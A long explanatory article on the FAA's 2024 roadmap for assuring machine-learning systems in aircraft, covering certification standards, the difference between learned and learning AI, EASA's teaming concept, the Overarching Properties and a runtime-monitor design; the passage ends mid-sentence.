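# The FAA's Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance

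## How aircraft software is approved, and why machine learning did not fit

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States. Before a new type of aircraft enters ordinary service, the agency certifies it by formally finding that the design meets the safety rules. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which the agency's head of aviation safety signed on 23 July 2024, is a 31-page plan for extending certification to systems built by machine learning. In machine learning, engineers choose a mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure sets those numbers until the outputs match a large set of examples. The engineers do not write out the rules the program follows.

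The FAA uses the term "safety assurance" for the activities and records that justify a claim that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation had established methods for assuring conventional software long before 2024. These methods depend on a designer being able to explain every part of the design, which nobody can do for a system built with machine learning.

### From hazard to assurance level

The rules are short and general. They require a designer to show that a system performs its intended function and that its failures are mitigated to an acceptable level. Regulators call such rules performance-based because they specify the result but not the method. The usual methods come from industry standards that the FAA accepts as a "means of compliance", but a designer may propose a different one.

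What is acceptable depends on how bad the failure would be. Early in a project, engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment, in which they consider what would happen if each function of the aircraft were lost or malfunctioned, and put each failure into one of five classes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular that replaced a 1988 version five weeks after the roadmap was signed, gives the classes and limits for large aircraft. The last column shows the matching software level.

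| Hazard class | Typical effect | Tolerated probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a few serious or fatal injuries | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; a little more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ or less | D |
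| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no limit | E |

The limits are looser for light aircraft. FAA guidance from 2011 (AC 23.1309-1E) shows how the agency derived the limit for small single-engine aeroplanes. These had about one fatal accident in poor visibility per 10,000 flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of those accidents, or one per 100,000 hours. The agency assumed about ten possible catastrophic failures per aeroplane and divided this rate equally among them, which gives a limit of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour for each. The matching software level is C, whereas an airliner would need level A.

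Probabilities of this kind suit parts that wear out, not design errors, which are either in the program or not. Engineers once looked for these errors by testing a system exhaustively, but the FAA notes in the 2024 circular that for complex systems this may be impossible, because nobody can list all the states, or impractical, because there are too many tests. Applicants therefore rely on a disciplined development process, which must be stricter when the possible failure is worse. A letter called the design assurance level (DAL) sets how strict the process must be.

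Three documents divide up the work. ARP4754, from the engineering body SAE International, covers the development of the aircraft and its systems. ARP4761, also from SAE, supplies the methods of safety assessment, such as fault trees, and the two together yield the level. DO-178C, from the standards organisation RTCA, then lists the objectives that software of each level must meet. (A companion, DO-254, does the same for electronic hardware.)

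### An altitude alert, from rule to code

Traceability is central to DO-178C. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) describes it as a two-way link in which every line of code traces to a requirement and every requirement traces to code.

Turbojet aircraft in the United States must carry an altitude alert. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), one permitted design warns the pilot by light and sound on approaching a preselected altitude, early enough to level off there. In the FAA's *Altitude Alerting Devices/Systems* (1969), the agency described a device that gave its visual signal 1,000 feet before the chosen altitude and its aural signal 500 feet before. A manufacturer building the same thing in software might write this chain for the sound:

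1. Aircraft requirement: warn the crew in time to level off at the selected altitude.
2. System requirement: light a lamp with 1,000 feet to go and sound a tone with 500 feet to go.
3. High-level software requirement: sound the tone once, when the gap between current and selected altitude first falls to 500 feet, in climb or descent.
4. Low-level software requirement: compute the absolute difference between the two altitudes; if it is 500 or less and the tone has not yet sounded, sound it and record that it has.
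5. Code: `if abs(selected - current) <= 500 and not tone_given:`, followed by two lines that sound the tone and set the record.

Suppose the programmer forgets `abs`. In a descent from 12,000 feet to 10,000, the subtraction gives −2,000, which is less than 500, so the tone sounds immediately, 1,500 feet too early. A reviewer can catch the mistake by comparing the line of code with requirement 4, and a descent test written from requirement 3 also exposes it.

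DO-178C adds a check called structural coverage. Engineers run the tests they derived from the requirements and record which parts of the code are executed. Code that is never executed suggests a missing test or a function that is not in the requirements.

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences. For the altitude alert, the altitude reading might freeze or the lamp might burn out. A sample table in the FAA's 2011 guidance for small aeroplanes lists the loss of aural warnings as major, with the caveat that the class depends on the system being monitored. If the altitude alert gets the same rating, its software is Level C and needs the whole chain above.

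### A runway detector, and where the trace stops

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean have together studied a neural network that locates a runway in camera images during an approach. Its high-level requirements are like those for conventional software. The aircraft needs the runway's position, and the system must supply it to a stated accuracy, from a stated distance, in stated light and weather.

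Below that, engineers collect labelled images and train a network. A typical unit in it computes

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the x's are pixel values or the outputs of earlier units, and the weights w and the offset b are the numbers that training sets. The network is a great many of these units in layers. Once training ends, the engineers freeze the numbers.

Tracing upward from the code also works at first. The code consists of loops that multiply and add, and each loop matches the mathematical description of the network. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) and the FAA's roadmap both treat that description as the low-level software requirements. The trace breaks one step up, between the trained network and the requirement to find the runway. The 500 in the altitude alert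 has a written reason, but the only reason an engineer could give for a weight of 0.0371 in the network is that, together with all the other weights, it reduced the error on the training images. The survey *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that traceability can therefore no longer show that the implementation is complete.

The other checks depend on that missing link. A reviewer can confirm that the multiplications are right but cannot spot the network's equivalent of the forgotten `abs`. Structural coverage is nearly useless because the code has few branches and the weights determine the behaviour. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a test in which a single random input covered 100% of the code. FMEA still works for a failed camera or processor. But a network might also mistake a taxiway for the runway when every component is working, and the FAA concedes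 that such anomalous behaviour may not be "identified, or even identifiable".

DO-178C has a category for parameter files, such as configuration tables, but classifying a network's weights this way does not solve the problem. The standard requires verification of all the behaviour that results from the file, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider practical for small parameter sets and impossible for a large network. The training images cannot replace the missing requirements either. If the images define correct behaviour, nobody can say that the image set itself is wrong, and a set without snow-covered runways would count as a complete specification.

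Relying on testing alone is not practical at the higher levels either. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour requires about 300,000 hours of representative testing without a failure, and showing that it is below 10⁻⁹ requires about three billion.

Dmitriev and colleagues did review the objectives for Level D, which covers software whose failure would be minor, and concluded that a network with frozen weights could meet them all under the existing standard. DO-178C's objectives for low-level requirements do not apply at that level, so an applicant would not have to account for the broken link. This helps get low-risk systems approved, but it does not make the network any better understood, because the standard requires less when a failure would be minor.

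### The industry's own account

Industry had reached a similar conclusion by then. In 2019, SAE and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, formed a joint committee to write a standard for machine learning. Its first publication was an 86-page statement of concerns, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which SAE International issued under the same title on 30 April 2021. The committee reviewed the current software, hardware and system standards against a typical machine-learning project. EUROCAE described the result as a gap analysis of "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used". Warwick's trade-press article, *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, reported the conclusion that the existing standards were inadequate for safety-critical uses and that the industry would have to develop new means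 of compliance.

The committee considered only systems that stop learning before they enter service, and deferred those that keep learning in operation. Dmitriev and colleagues were also concerned that the statement did not discuss the standards' individual objectives in detail.

The 2021 survey predicted no change to European regulation for systems trained offline, and the FAA likewise expects its performance-based rules to be adequate for them. But there was no accepted way to show that a trained system meets those rules.

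### The ACAS X precedent

The FAA writes in the roadmap's introduction that aviation had already used machine learning to develop a collision-avoidance system. The older system, TCAS, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, and engineers designed its logic around scenarios. According to the FAA, the newer standard, ACAS X, replaced that logic with "weighted risk models developed through machine learning".

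Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, present collision avoidance as a problem of deciding under uncertainty, with noisy sensors and pilots who respond in different ways. Researchers used dynamic programming to produce the decision logic, according to Asmar (2013), *Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*.

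It works like this. Engineers write down the possible states of an encounter (relative positions and speeds), the available advisories, the probability that each advisory leads from one state to another, and a cost for every outcome, very high for a collision and small for a needless alert. A computer then finds the lowest expected cost V of each state s by solving

V(s) = minₐ [ C(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ],

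where a is an advisory, C its immediate cost, P the probability of moving to the next state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The results go into a lookup table, which the aircraft consults in flight.

No training set of examples defines the right answers here. People chose the probabilities and costs, so a reviewer can dispute any of them and recompute any entry in the table from them. Like the FAA, a computing centre's page, MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, loosely describes the family as using machine learning. The label is partly understandable, because reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, tackles the same equation when the probabilities are unknown. Dmitriev and colleagues list ACAS Xu, the version for large uncrewed aircraft, as a possible use of neural networks, but that use is separate from the optimisation that produces the logic.

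ACAS X is therefore a weaker precedent than the roadmap's sentence suggests. It shows that aviation can standardise logic that a computer worked out and no person wrote line by line. But it helps little with the runway detector, because nobody has a written model from which to recompute the answer.

### How the roadmap came about

The FAA's formal work on the question began with Section 741 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, which directed the agency to prepare, in consultation with NASA, a research plan for certifying new technologies. The resulting *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* found that current practice relied on low-level traceability and repeatable tests that were not appropriate or feasible for many AI technologies, and that it had no provisions for training and test data. The plan assumed a "locked" algorithm, which no longer learns once deployed. It mainly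 addressed software for air traffic management, so makers of aircraft equipment still had no plan of their own.

Manufacturers pressed for a roadmap through the FAA's Research, Engineering, and Development Advisory Committee, whose aircraft safety subcommittee requested a phased one in spring 2022. The FAA replied by citing its work with NASA on autonomy. In a finding reproduced in Pham's *Roadmap to AI/ML at the FAA*, the subcommittee objected that machine learning is distinct from autonomy, since a learned system might only advise the crew and an autonomous one might use entirely conventional software. Companies were reluctant to put machine learning into products because they could not tell how certification would go. The subcommittee wanted to know in what order the FAA would issue guidance on systems of different criticality, on training and test data, and on updates to certified models.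 It dismissed other regulators' roadmaps as "vague, ambiguous, and not useful" to industry.

Trung Pham, whom the FAA had hired in June 2022 as its chief scientific and technical adviser on AI, led the response. EASA had published its first AI roadmap in 2020, and Pham argued that the FAA's later start was an advantage because an agency that goes second can learn from the first. His slides gave the examples of Windows, which followed DOS, and the iPhone, which followed the BlackBerry. The project calendar ran from January to October 2023 and ended with the roadmap's release.

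The work took longer. According to the timeline in Pham (2024), *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, writing began in May 2023. The FAA reviewed drafts internally in September 2023 and in January and April 2024, and discussed them with industry in October 2023 and March 2024. A final draft was ready in June 2024. David Boulter, the associate administrator for aviation safety, signed it on 23 July, and Pham dates the first official release to August.

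## What the 2024 roadmap says: its scope, its principles and the line between learned and learning AI

The roadmap's main purpose is to give companies a path to assuring AI in aircraft and "related systems for inflight operations". The FAA started with only that purpose but widened the plan while writing it, because meetings with industry had shown that AI might also help people find and reduce risks. It left out AI that only makes the use of airspace more efficient. It also left out broader uses of AI within the agency, which it planned to cover in a separate strategy.

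The roadmap also leaves ethics out of its scope, except where bias makes a system less safe, because the FAA has authority over the safe flight of civil aircraft but not over AI's effects on society. Its example is a pilot health monitor that works better for some ethnic groups than for others. The designer must show that the monitor works for the whole pilot community, and a high average detection rate would not show this. Suppose a monitor catches every medical emergency among 95% of pilots but misses one in five among the other 5%. If emergencies are equally common in both groups, it still catches 99% overall. EASA, by contrast, asks for an ethics assessment of every machine-learning system.

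The FAA's highest priority for AI as a safety tool is finding accident precursors, the events and patterns in flight data that tend to come before an accident. This is also the most mature use. Software development comes next, because large language models might write tests and trace requirements more reliably than people do by hand, although the agency concedes that they can also invent material. In the longer run, it suggests, a single AI system might review all of an aircraft's compliance documents and point out gaps, which no one person can do because modern aircraft are too complex. A company that uses AI for such work remains responsible for its product and for showing compliance.

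### Seven principles

The FAA lists seven principles to guide its requirements and methods for AI:

- Work within the aviation ecosystem: use existing safety requirements and methods, except where they prove inadequate.
- Focus on safety assurance and safety enhancements: address safety within the regulatory framework.
- Avoid personification: treat AI as an algorithm or a computer, never as a human.
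- Differentiate between learned and learning AI: use separate assurance methods for systems that stay fixed in service and systems that go on changing.
- Take an incremental approach: revise the methods as real projects provide experience.
- Leverage the safety continuum: start with lower-risk applications.
- Leverage industry consensus standards: adopt them where they provide an acceptable means of compliance.

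Working within the existing system limits what the FAA counts as an AI problem. If a pilot misreads a display or stops watching the autopilot, the FAA treats this as a human-factors problem, for which it already has guidance, even if the display uses a neural network. The FAA treats it as an AI problem only if the AI adds a risk that other automation might not have.

### Learned AI and learning AI

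A learned AI implementation is "static in the operating environment". Engineers train it beforehand, and that version goes through safety assurance before it enters service. A learning AI implementation is "dynamic in the operating environment", because the system that flies includes a learning mechanism. Nobody can qualify each version, so the FAA concludes that assurance must address the learning itself. The agency avoided the common terms "offline" and "online" learning because readers might take "online" to mean connected to the internet.

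The runway detector can be learned or learning AI. In the learned case, engineers freeze the weights and show that this version finds the runway to the stated accuracy in the stated conditions, and the FAA accepts it as part of the aircraft. Suppose camera images recorded in service then show that the network often misses the runway when low sun reflects off wet tarmac. The engineers add those images to the training set and retrain the network. Retraining can change any of the weights, so a network that now detects runways in glare may have become worse at night, and the engineers cannot limit their checks to wet runways. The new version needs its own safety assurance before the fleet can use it.

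The version already in service stays under the aircraft's continued operational safety programme, the ordinary process for monitoring a certified design. The same process handles changes in the world, such as a new type of runway lighting that looks different to the camera. In-service data can expose a fault quickly, but each correction must be assured before it enters service. The FAA therefore wants methods whose requirements for a revision are "sufficient and proportional", though it does not specify what those would be.

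Now let the network update itself in flight. After each landing, an onboard computer compares the runway position that the network gave with the position from satellite navigation, and adjusts every weight w by a small step,

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w,

where L measures the error and η sets the size of the step. After the first landing, the network is no longer the one that the FAA accepted. A fleet of 200 aircraft making six landings a day each would produce 1,200 new versions daily.

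Some of those versions would be worse than the original. The FAA warns of systems that learn "anomalous, ungeneralizable, or inaccurate information". If the satellite position is 30 metres off, the network learns the wrong position as correct. If an aircraft spends the winter flying to snow-covered airports, its network may adapt to snow and become less accurate on dry runways.

The FAA writes that learning systems, unlike learned ones, may need new rules for active performance monitoring or recurrent certification. A certificate stays valid because nobody may change the design without further approval, and a system that changes its own weights doesn't meet that condition. Recurrent certification would repeat the approval at intervals, but monitoring would still be needed in between because the network could go wrong soon after passing.

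The FAA gives learning AI a lower priority because it poses extensive difficulties and needs more research first. The agency expects the subject to stay at the discovery stage for more than three years. Demand is probably another reason, since manufacturers told the agency they wanted to begin with complex algorithms and image processing, which a frozen network can handle. EASA likewise limited its 2024 guidance to models frozen at the time of approval. The FAA is more open to learning AI on the ground. It describes maintenance software that compares a component with a computer model of it, and sees a particular benefit in software that can learn over time.

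The roadmap classifies a system as learned or learning AI by whether it changes in service, whatever technique engineers used to train it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the rewards it receives. A flight controller trained this way in a simulator is learned AI if engineers freeze it before installing it. A network trained on labelled images becomes learning AI if the training continues in flight. EASA's guidance had a different boundary in 2024, when it left out reinforcement learning even for frozen models. EASA (2026) took it up only in a draft released in June of that year.

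#### Fixed weights with a changing memory

The FAA's definitions do not clearly settle the case of a system that has fixed weights but stores information as it operates. Such a system computes

y = f(x, m; w),

where x is the current input, w the frozen weights and m the contents of the memory. Some memory is harmless. The altitude alert keeps a record that its tone has sounded, and nobody would call it a learning system. But suppose the runway detector stores images from every landing and compares each new view with them. It may then give different answers to the same scene in March and in June, although no weight has changed. A language model that receives notes from earlier flights along with each new question works in much the same way.

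Part of the FAA's wording makes this learned AI, since the algorithm is fixed and remains under the "direct control of the designer". But the system also "adapts in the operational environment", which is how the agency describes learning AI. The purpose of the distinction is a better guide. The FAA separates the two because nobody can qualify every version of a changing system in advance. If the memory holds only the last ten camera frames and clears at shutdown, engineers can treat it as one more input and test the system over that input's range. If the memory accumulates for months, they face much the same problem as with changing weights, including stored errors that spoil later answers. On this reading, a system with frozen weights would count as learned AI only if the evidence gathered before service also covered the states its memory can reach.

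### Why AI cannot be a copilot

The rule against personifying AI is partly about responsibility. When automation takes over a pilot's task, the FAA holds that responsibility for it shifts from the pilot to the system's designer, who must specify which responsibilities belong to people and which requirements belong to machines. Calling the machine a colleague blurs this distinction, because a colleague can be at fault. In the agency's view, AI may control some flight functions but "is not accountable for anything". The designer and maintainer are, unless the law places the responsibility elsewhere.

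The rule also concerns what pilots expect when something goes wrong. A human copilot who cannot find the runway will usually hesitate or ask, but the runway detector might mark a taxiway in perfect visibility without indicating any uncertainty. A pilot who thinks of the detector as a person will look for the wrong warning signs. The FAA wants pilots to know a system's modes and malfunctions, and to understand that it is not another human with whom they can "reason or negotiate". The agency bases this on aviation's experience with complex automation and cites no experiment on whether giving a system a name or a voice changes how pilots react.

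AI therefore cannot be a copilot, although it can perform autopilot functions. Nor can it be part of crew resource management, the practices by which crew members share work and check one another. The FAA avoids speaking of trust in AI, and it considers product names like Siri and Alexa effective marketing but a poor model for aviation. Halldale's *Sorry, Siri. Apologies, Alexa. You Cannot Be a Virtual Co-Pilot* reports that Avinash Pinto of the research organisation MITRE made the same case at meetings with the FAA and industry in July 2024. The rule limits the roles AI can be given more than the words used to describe it, since the FAA itself describes one use of AI as a tool "to understand the surrounding workspace".

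### EASA's "human-AI teaming"

Four months before the roadmap, EASA wrote in a concept paper that AI-based systems "will soon become teammates". EASA uses the term "human-AI teaming" for two arrangements. In cooperation, the system helps a person reach that person's goal, and the designer divides the tasks in advance. In collaboration, the person and the system pursue a shared goal, exchange information about the situation and reassign tasks as it changes. During a descent, for example, the system might manage speed with the throttle and airbrakes while the pilot controls attitude and trim.

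EASA's fullest example is Proxima, an imagined system on a commercial aircraft with a single pilot. On a flight from Paris to Frankfurt, the autopilot fails during the approach and the pilot has to fly by hand. Proxima could take over the navigation and the radio, manage failures and lower the landing gear. It would monitor the pilot's workload through cameras and sensors, and converse with the pilot in ordinary language.

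The new concept is needed because of the authority that such systems have. When EASA announced the paper, it argued that systems that make decisions automatically under human oversight need design principles for safe interaction. A designer could not work out from a list of the machine's functions how the pilot learns that a task has passed between pilot and system, or how the pilot can overrule the system.

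The two regulators agree on more than their vocabulary suggests. Both keep accountability with people, though EASA stresses the person using the system and the FAA stresses the designer. EASA also rejects systems that could make users overreliant or emotionally attached. It even has its own rule against personification, under which people have "situation awareness" and machines have only "situation representation". (It then writes of "shared situation awareness" anyway, for ease of reading.)

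EASA and the FAA disagree about negotiation. EASA wants a collaborating system to recognise a poor strategy and argue for a better one, while the FAA wants pilots to understand that they cannot negotiate with a machine. Passing tasks between the pilot and the system in flight also makes it harder for a designer to fix in advance who is responsible for what. EASA limits this problem by fixing the full set of tasks the system may take on and letting only one party hold a task at a time. With good records, an investigator could then establish who was responsible for the radio when a call was missed. It is less certain that a busy pilot would have known at the time, which is close to the FAA's concern.

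EASA has kept the idea of human-AI teaming. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that the agency's November 2025 rule proposal still referred to "AI-human teaming". In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) used the label "human-AI cooperation or collaboration". But the June 2026 draft still calls the closer form human-AI teaming, according to mefby's unsigned blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026).

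### The 2025 framework for automation

The FAA has since extended its rule to all automation. Its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation*, issued in September 2025, treats AI-based systems as one form of automation and states that "Automation is a tool, not a person." The FAA asks designers, pilots and operators to avoid words such as "teaming" and "assistant".

The FAA describes automation in terms of tasks rather than a team. It argues that designers automate particular tasks, never the aircraft itself, so a phrase like "autonomous aircraft" does not help anyone set requirements. The agency sorts automated tasks into four categories. The last column below is an illustration and does not come from the FAA.

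| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot supervise? | Can the pilot do the task? | A landing system with a runway detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No | Yes | Yes | Outlines the runway on a display while the pilot lands |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lands while the pilot watches, ready to take over |
| Alternative | Yes | No | Yes | Lands unsupervised in some weather; the pilot lands in the rest |
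| Autonomous | Yes | No | No | Lands in all conditions; the pilot has no means of doing so |

The category affects how reliable the system must be and what qualifications the pilot needs. A supervised system can make some mistakes safely if the pilot notices them in time. An autonomous system has no such backup for its task, so the FAA requires it to find the right behaviour for "all possible operational conditions", which is very demanding for a neural network.

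The FAA also holds the manufacturer responsible for producing systems that perform their intended function, and the pilot responsible for conducting the flight safely with those systems in the conditions that actually occur. A company that modifies a system can take over the manufacturer's responsibility. The manufacturer has to design for the performance it can expect from pilots, so it cannot justify a weak system by assuming that the pilot will always be attentive. The FAA warns that pilots may rely too much on automation and lose skills that they seldom practise.

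Calling Proxima a "teammate" can obscure whether the pilot has to supervise it. Under the FAA's scheme, the applicant must decide this for each task before approval. If the radio is a supervised task, the pilot must monitor Proxima's calls while flying by hand, when help is most needed. If it is an alternative task, the pilot can leave the radio to Proxima, but the designer must show that Proxima handles it safely without supervision.

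## How the roadmap proposes to show that a learned system is safe

In the roadmap, the FAA proposes to develop methods on real projects rather than presenting a finished method, starting with projects where a failure would do little harm. It doubts that one type of evidence could suit all AI applications, because the techniques and their uses differ so much. For each project, the company and the FAA agree on criteria in an issue paper, which records how that company will show compliance on a novel point. The FAA then generalises from several projects.

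The risk depends on both the aircraft and the function. Society accepts more risk from an experimental flight or a small drone than from a scheduled airliner, and the FAA calls this range the safety continuum. The FAA suggests that level D may be enough for a system on a small drone even if its failure could lead to loss of control, while such a system on an airliner could need level A. A company could therefore try the runway detector on a drone, or as an airliner display that the pilot is free to ignore, long before letting it steer a landing.

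### What flight hours can prove

Suppose a system fails at random, at a rate of r per hour. The chance of seeing no failure in n hours is e^(−rn). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, engineers need enough hours that a system failing at rate r would have only a 5% chance of getting through them without a failure:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 / r ≈ 3/r.

The table applies this to the limits for large aircraft in the FAA's 2024 circular. The last column assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

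| Hazard class | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

A single aircraft flying without a break would need about 342,000 years to reach three billion hours. These requirements also assume no failures. One failure raises the requirement from 3/r to about 4.7/r, or 470,000 hours for the major class. The hours must also be representative, because a year of flying in clear weather provides little evidence about how the system performs in snow. And since each retrained version of a learned system is a new system, the count may have to start again after retraining.

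Conventional software could not pass such a test either. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods require an excessive amount of testing. They found that this is also true of reliability growth models, which project how a program improves as engineers remove its faults. Regulators instead rely on how rigorously the software was developed, and a DO-178C level does not imply any failure rate.

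Learned systems weaken that support, because nobody can trace the weights to requirements. The safety case then depends more on testing, which is less informative for a network than for a physical part. If a bracket holds under loads of 10 and 12 tonnes, an engineer can infer that it holds under 11. Neogi (2024) points out in *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, a NASA presentation to an FAA meeting, that this inference relies on the continuity of physical phenomena. A network may be right about two similar images and wrong about a third. Neogi expects a more rigorous design process to produce better networks, but does not accept the process as sufficient evidence by itself.

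Experience with low-risk systems is still useful. Flying a drone fleet for 300,000 hours can expose errors that nobody predicted, show whether the designers described the operating conditions adequately, and give FAA staff practice in judging such systems. But it cannot show that a system fails only once in a billion hours rather than once in 100,000, and the results do not automatically apply to another network, camera or aircraft. Moving up to the higher levels therefore requires a different kind of evidence.

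### Separating the model from the machine

The FAA first separates the trained model, which it treats as "just a mathematical function", from the implementation of that function in software and hardware, which it treats as entirely traditional.

The runway detector's function takes the pixels of an image and returns a position. Engineers must show that these positions are good enough. They must separately show that the aircraft's computer calculates the same function, within rounding error and in time, which they can do with the established methods. They might also run the same images through the original model and the flight computer and compare the outputs.

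This keeps decades of software practice in use but doesn't address the hard part. The difficulty depends on the application. The FAA plans to study three uses: solving equations that are too slow to solve in flight, recognising features of an image, and perceiving the surroundings. In the first, engineers can compare the output with a right answer. Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* describes a collision-avoidance network that imitates an already validated logic table. Engineers can check that network against the table, but they have no such table for the runway detector.

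### Intent, correctness and innocuity

For the model itself, the roadmap suggests a framework called the Overarching Properties. It grew out of a workshop that the FAA sponsored in December 2015, whose participants wanted to reduce the many objectives in the existing standards to a few general ones. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, sets out the result. A product deserves approval if it has three properties:

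- **Intent:** the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete, compared with what the people concerned actually need.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the description says, under the operating conditions that people can foresee.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the description does not call for has no unacceptable effect on safety.

Suppose the description of the runway detector requires only that it locate a runway in the image. At an airport with two parallel runways, the detector could meet that requirement by marking the wrong one. The description is at fault, so the detector lacks the property of intent. If the description specifies the assigned runway, but the position the detector reports for it in ordinary rain is off by more than the permitted distance, the detector lacks correctness.

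Innocuity covers behaviour that nobody specified. In conventional software, this might come from a leftover function, which engineers can find with a coverage check and delete. A neural network has no such separate part to find, and the same weights that respond to runway edges might also respond to a canal or a row of greenhouses. Engineers cannot remove one response without disturbing the other.

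They cannot search for all such responses either. Even an image of 8 by 16 pixels with 256 shades of grey has about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions. Most are meaningless noise, but nobody has a rule that picks out all the ones a camera might see. Daw and Holloway therefore require the safety case to explain how the system stays safe when it receives inputs outside the tested range. The FAA calls assuring innocuity the "largest challenge for AI" and wants research that collects the kinds of aberrant behaviour learned systems show, so that designers can plan for them.

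The framework does not prescribe how to demonstrate the properties. Its working group spent much of 2017 and 2018 trying to write evaluation criteria, until European case studies revealed problems with that approach. The group then turned to explicit arguments, in which an applicant states a claim, the premises that support it and the evidence for each premise. Daw and Holloway point out that the applicant must then justify the objectives as well as the activities that meet them, whereas an ordinary standard supplies the objectives.

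This gives companies freedom, but it leaves regulators with more to judge. Holloway acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had conclusively shown the three properties to be sufficient for approval. In *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (2025), Varchev, Staudacher and colleagues applied the properties to three aviation systems and found that the arguments shared some features but used different strategies. An argument that the FAA accepts for one system may therefore give the next applicant only limited help.

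### The FAA-funded study of a level A network

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, July 2026) reports the most demanding published trial of the framework, two years after the roadmap. The researchers worked at GE companies with FAA funding, but the report does not represent FAA policy. They had already applied the properties to a network that monitors the health of a backup battery, a level D function, and they judged that the arguments sufficiently considered all the safety risks. In Daw and Holloway's view, the study established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness because of doubts about how representative the data were.

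For the new study, the GE team invented a system that keeps an aircraft's nose aligned with the runway centreline after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings feed three separate channels. Each channel has a filter that rejects unsuitable images and a network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A flight management system combines the three results and sends commands to the autopilot. The team assumed level A because a steering error during landing could be catastrophic.

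#### The network and its data

Other researchers had already trained the network on flight simulator images showing one runway from a camera on the right wing of a Cessna. They shrank each image to 8 by 16 pixels to keep the network simple. The GE team chose a version trained on 179,327 images covering morning, afternoon, overcast and night conditions.

A network trained on varied conditions had a mean squared error on test images of between 2.7 and 3.7 in the three daytime conditions and 15.7 at night. The variety clearly helped, since a network trained only on morning images had an error of 103 at night. But the first network's night error was still four to six times its daytime error. The team used this network to develop its arguments and did not present it as fit to fly.

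#### The argument

The case for intent needs complete, verifiable requirements, and training data that match the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples. For correctness, engineers must verify both the trained model and its implementation on data that the developers did not use, because the network might otherwise do well only on examples the developers had seen.

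For innocuity, the team could not examine the network part by part. It worked backwards from harm:

1. Identify every way in which the network's behaviour could contribute to an unacceptable effect on the aircraft.
2. For each one, write a requirement that mitigates it, either on the network and its filter or on equipment further down the line.
3. Conclude that no part of the network can cause an unacceptable effect, because any such effect would already be on the list and have a mitigation.

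One requirement, meant to address distorted images, is that the training data include all known, non-adversarial variations that can affect the output. Another addresses wrong answers to ordinary images, which a network cannot detect. It requires the flight management system to announce a failure if all three channels disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

The third step follows only if the list in the first step is complete. Paul and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is hard to prove mathematically that engineers have identified every failure condition. The argument therefore replaces the search for unknown behaviour with a claim that a safety assessment has found all of it. This helps because reviewers can challenge a list and add to it, but the original uncertainty remains.

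The requirement on disagreement also has a gap, because three networks with the same training could make the same mistake at night. They would agree, so the system would announce nothing. Butler and Finelli had identified independent failure as the key assumption behind fault-tolerant software, which relies on separately written versions. There is less reason to expect independent failures from copies of one network than from separately written programs. An announcement would also help little in the study's second scenario, where no human is available to take over.

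#### Assumptions and open questions

The argument covers only the network and its filter, and applies only to networks trained on labelled examples. It assumes that engineers verify the cameras' image processing and the flight management system separately. The team did not supply the evidence a real applicant would need for each premise.

Paul and colleagues list open questions, including how to define an abnormal image for the filter, test whether a data set is representative, detect a network's failures in operation, and quantify its failure probability. The last question matters most for level A, because without a failure probability an applicant cannot use the argument to show that the system meets the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

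### Runtime assurance

The roadmap also proposes research on runtime assurance, which limits the harm a network can do without first explaining its behaviour. Applied to the runway detector, it could work like this:

1. The network estimates the runway's position and sends it to a monitor.
2. The monitor, a conventional program, compares the estimate with the position calculated from satellite navigation and a runway database.
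3. If the two differ by less than a set limit, say 50 metres, the autopilot uses the network's estimate.
4. If they differ by more, the monitor disconnects the network and a conventional backup flies a go-around, in which the aircraft stops descending and climbs away.

The monitor can be much less accurate than the network. A satellite position with an error of 30 metres is too rough to land by, but good enough to detect that the network's output is on a taxiway 150 metres from the runway. A network error of 20 metres may pass unnoticed, so engineers must still show by other means that such errors are rare or harmless.

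A monitor also changes the arithmetic of testing. If the network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one such error in a million, the combined rate is

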